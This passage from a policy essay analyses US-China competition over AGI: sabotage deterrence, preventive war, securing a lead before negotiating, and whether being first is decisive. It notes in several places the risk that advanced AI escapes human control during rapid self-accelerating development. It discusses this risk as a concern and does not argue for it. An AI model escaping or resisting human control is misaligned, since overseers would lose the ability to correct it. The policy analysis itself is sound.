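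The prospect of sabotage also lowers the expected value of racing for the United States from 1.6 to 1.24, so Washington would prefer even the unreliable deal worth 1.3. A Chinese threat of sabotage can therefore favour cooperation, as long as both governments understand the threat and an acceptable agreement is available. Without an agreement, the same threat could lead to an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence would stay stable. AI companies could use their own systems to strengthen their defences until a rival's only option was a missile strike. A government might also attack the wrong data centre because it misunderstood what was happening there. Even if deterrence worked, it could only delay progress, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers use smaller sites that are harder to find. Kaplan's statement about Anthropic's models suggests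 that this problem may arrive soon.

China could threaten the American advantage in chips without attacking the United States directly. The Cairo Review essay warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. That could start a war between nuclear powers. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers two motives for a war over AGI: securing its advantages and denying them to a rival. An American attempt to secure the lead could give China the second motive.

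*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats to attack, and recommends making societies more resilient. This approach would reduce the danger of escalation, but assurance still faces the commitment problem unless each country can check what the other is doing.

### Securing the lead before negotiating

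Anthropic favours a middle position, in which the United States first strengthens its lead, then slows down and negotiates from it. It thinks the United States and its allies already have a strong position and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Amodei explained this order in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that without very strong evidence of danger, both countries would rationally keep developing AI for its economic and military value. He called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct".

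This position is more cautious than racing, but to the Chinese government its first steps look much like the first steps towards dominance, because in both cases the United States tightens chip controls while its companies continue to improve their models.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop developing AI while China continues. He objects that Amodei does not explain what the country needs to lead in, by how much or for how long. The United States might have the best model for difficult mathematics while China has AI systems working in more factories and hospitals. Bauschard cares about whether one country can do something the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from.

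Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month overall lead does not fully answer Bauschard, because a Chinese system could be a year behind on most tasks and still disable American infrastructure. Before slowing down, Washington would need to compare particular capabilities, including its own defences, as well as the average performance of the two countries' models.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI might escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon of the state. This criticism is partly fair. Amodei does say that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, but he also says that American companies are carefully preventing such risks. If their precautions are inadequate, lengthening their lead could bring a loss of control sooner.

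Bauschard's most serious objection is that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a closing window, and China might act before the lead became permanent. Both countries could then feel pressed for time, the United States because China will eventually make enough chips, and China because American AI might become too powerful to resist. China's window would probably close first if transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, while the American window would probably close first if it arrives in the mid-2030s.

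Securing a lead creates a second commitment problem. Once the United States had a decisive advantage, no other country could make it keep its earlier promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that rivals might accept superintelligence in another country if they could be sure of sharing its benefits. However, they would have to rely on the winner's goodwill. An American promise to negotiate after winning the lead therefore gives Beijing little reason to wait peacefully.

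There is also no clear point at which Washington should stop building its lead and start negotiating. If strict enforcement worked and Chinese production expanded slowly, the compute ratio would keep rising until 2030, and officials could argue each year that waiting would bring better terms. If Chinese production expanded successfully, the lead would shrink after 2027, and officials might find they had waited too long. A government following this strategy would need to decide in advance how large a lead was enough or when talks would begin.

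The United States could avoid part of the problem by enforcing its existing controls while offering China the narrow agreement on mutual inspections that Marsh proposes as a first step. This agreement would not limit AI development, but it would give Beijing some evidence that the United States was not secretly seeking dominance, and it would leave room for a stronger deal later.

### Whether being first is decisive

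The case for racing and the fear of Chinese sabotage are both weaker if the first country to build AGI gains only a temporary advantage. In the two-period example, racing beats the original deal only if the United States keeps more than 0.6 of the later unit, so an early success that rivals soon copied would not be enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest imagining AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Whether being first is decisive therefore depends on the size of the lead, which rivals can keep small in several ways, including distilling or stealing models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think major AI companies will probably not be able to stop determined state thieves in the near future.

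A country also has to turn better AI into power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. An army needs factories to make its drones and people to maintain them, however good the software is. It also needs enough chips to use its models widely, as RAND argued in 2025.

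In July 2026, RAND (2026) compared AI competition to a pentathlon of five separate races, including those to develop AGI, gain military power from AI and use AI throughout the economy. It also argued that the value of AI depends on what remains after accidents, misuse and other disruption. By that standard, a country could reach AGI first and still do worse than a slower rival.

Leavy unintentionally gives another reason to doubt that there is only one race. He argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He says China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of China's Qwen models in six months. If that lead counts as winning, a larger American chip advantage has not prevented it.

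The main counterargument is that AI could speed up its own development. If the leader suddenly advanced ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would amount to almost six years of progress at today's pace. That might be enough to develop weapons or defences its rival could not match. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the first country to build superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage.

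But the rival would soon accelerate too, so the leader would have only months to turn its inventions into lasting power. It would also need to keep control of the AI while it was developing fastest and least predictably. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that faster acceleration makes it more likely that neither country would control the result. Fearon later gave another reason for doubt, arguing that nuclear weapons would still protect the country in second place. Hendrycks and colleagues worry, however, that AI could locate missile submarines or improve missile defences.

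Kreps and colleagues also consider the possibility that AGI would mainly give more people destructive capabilities. In that case, a country that built it first could still be vulnerable to terrorists or much weaker states. The United States and China would then share a reason to track chips and protect model weights, even if neither feared that the other would dominate the world.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter rapidly improving weapons, whatever path AI development takes. This strategy does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down. It would not require a large chip advantage or a promise from Beijing, so Washington could pursue it even after the window had closed. But it would help less against a superintelligent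 system that nobody could control.
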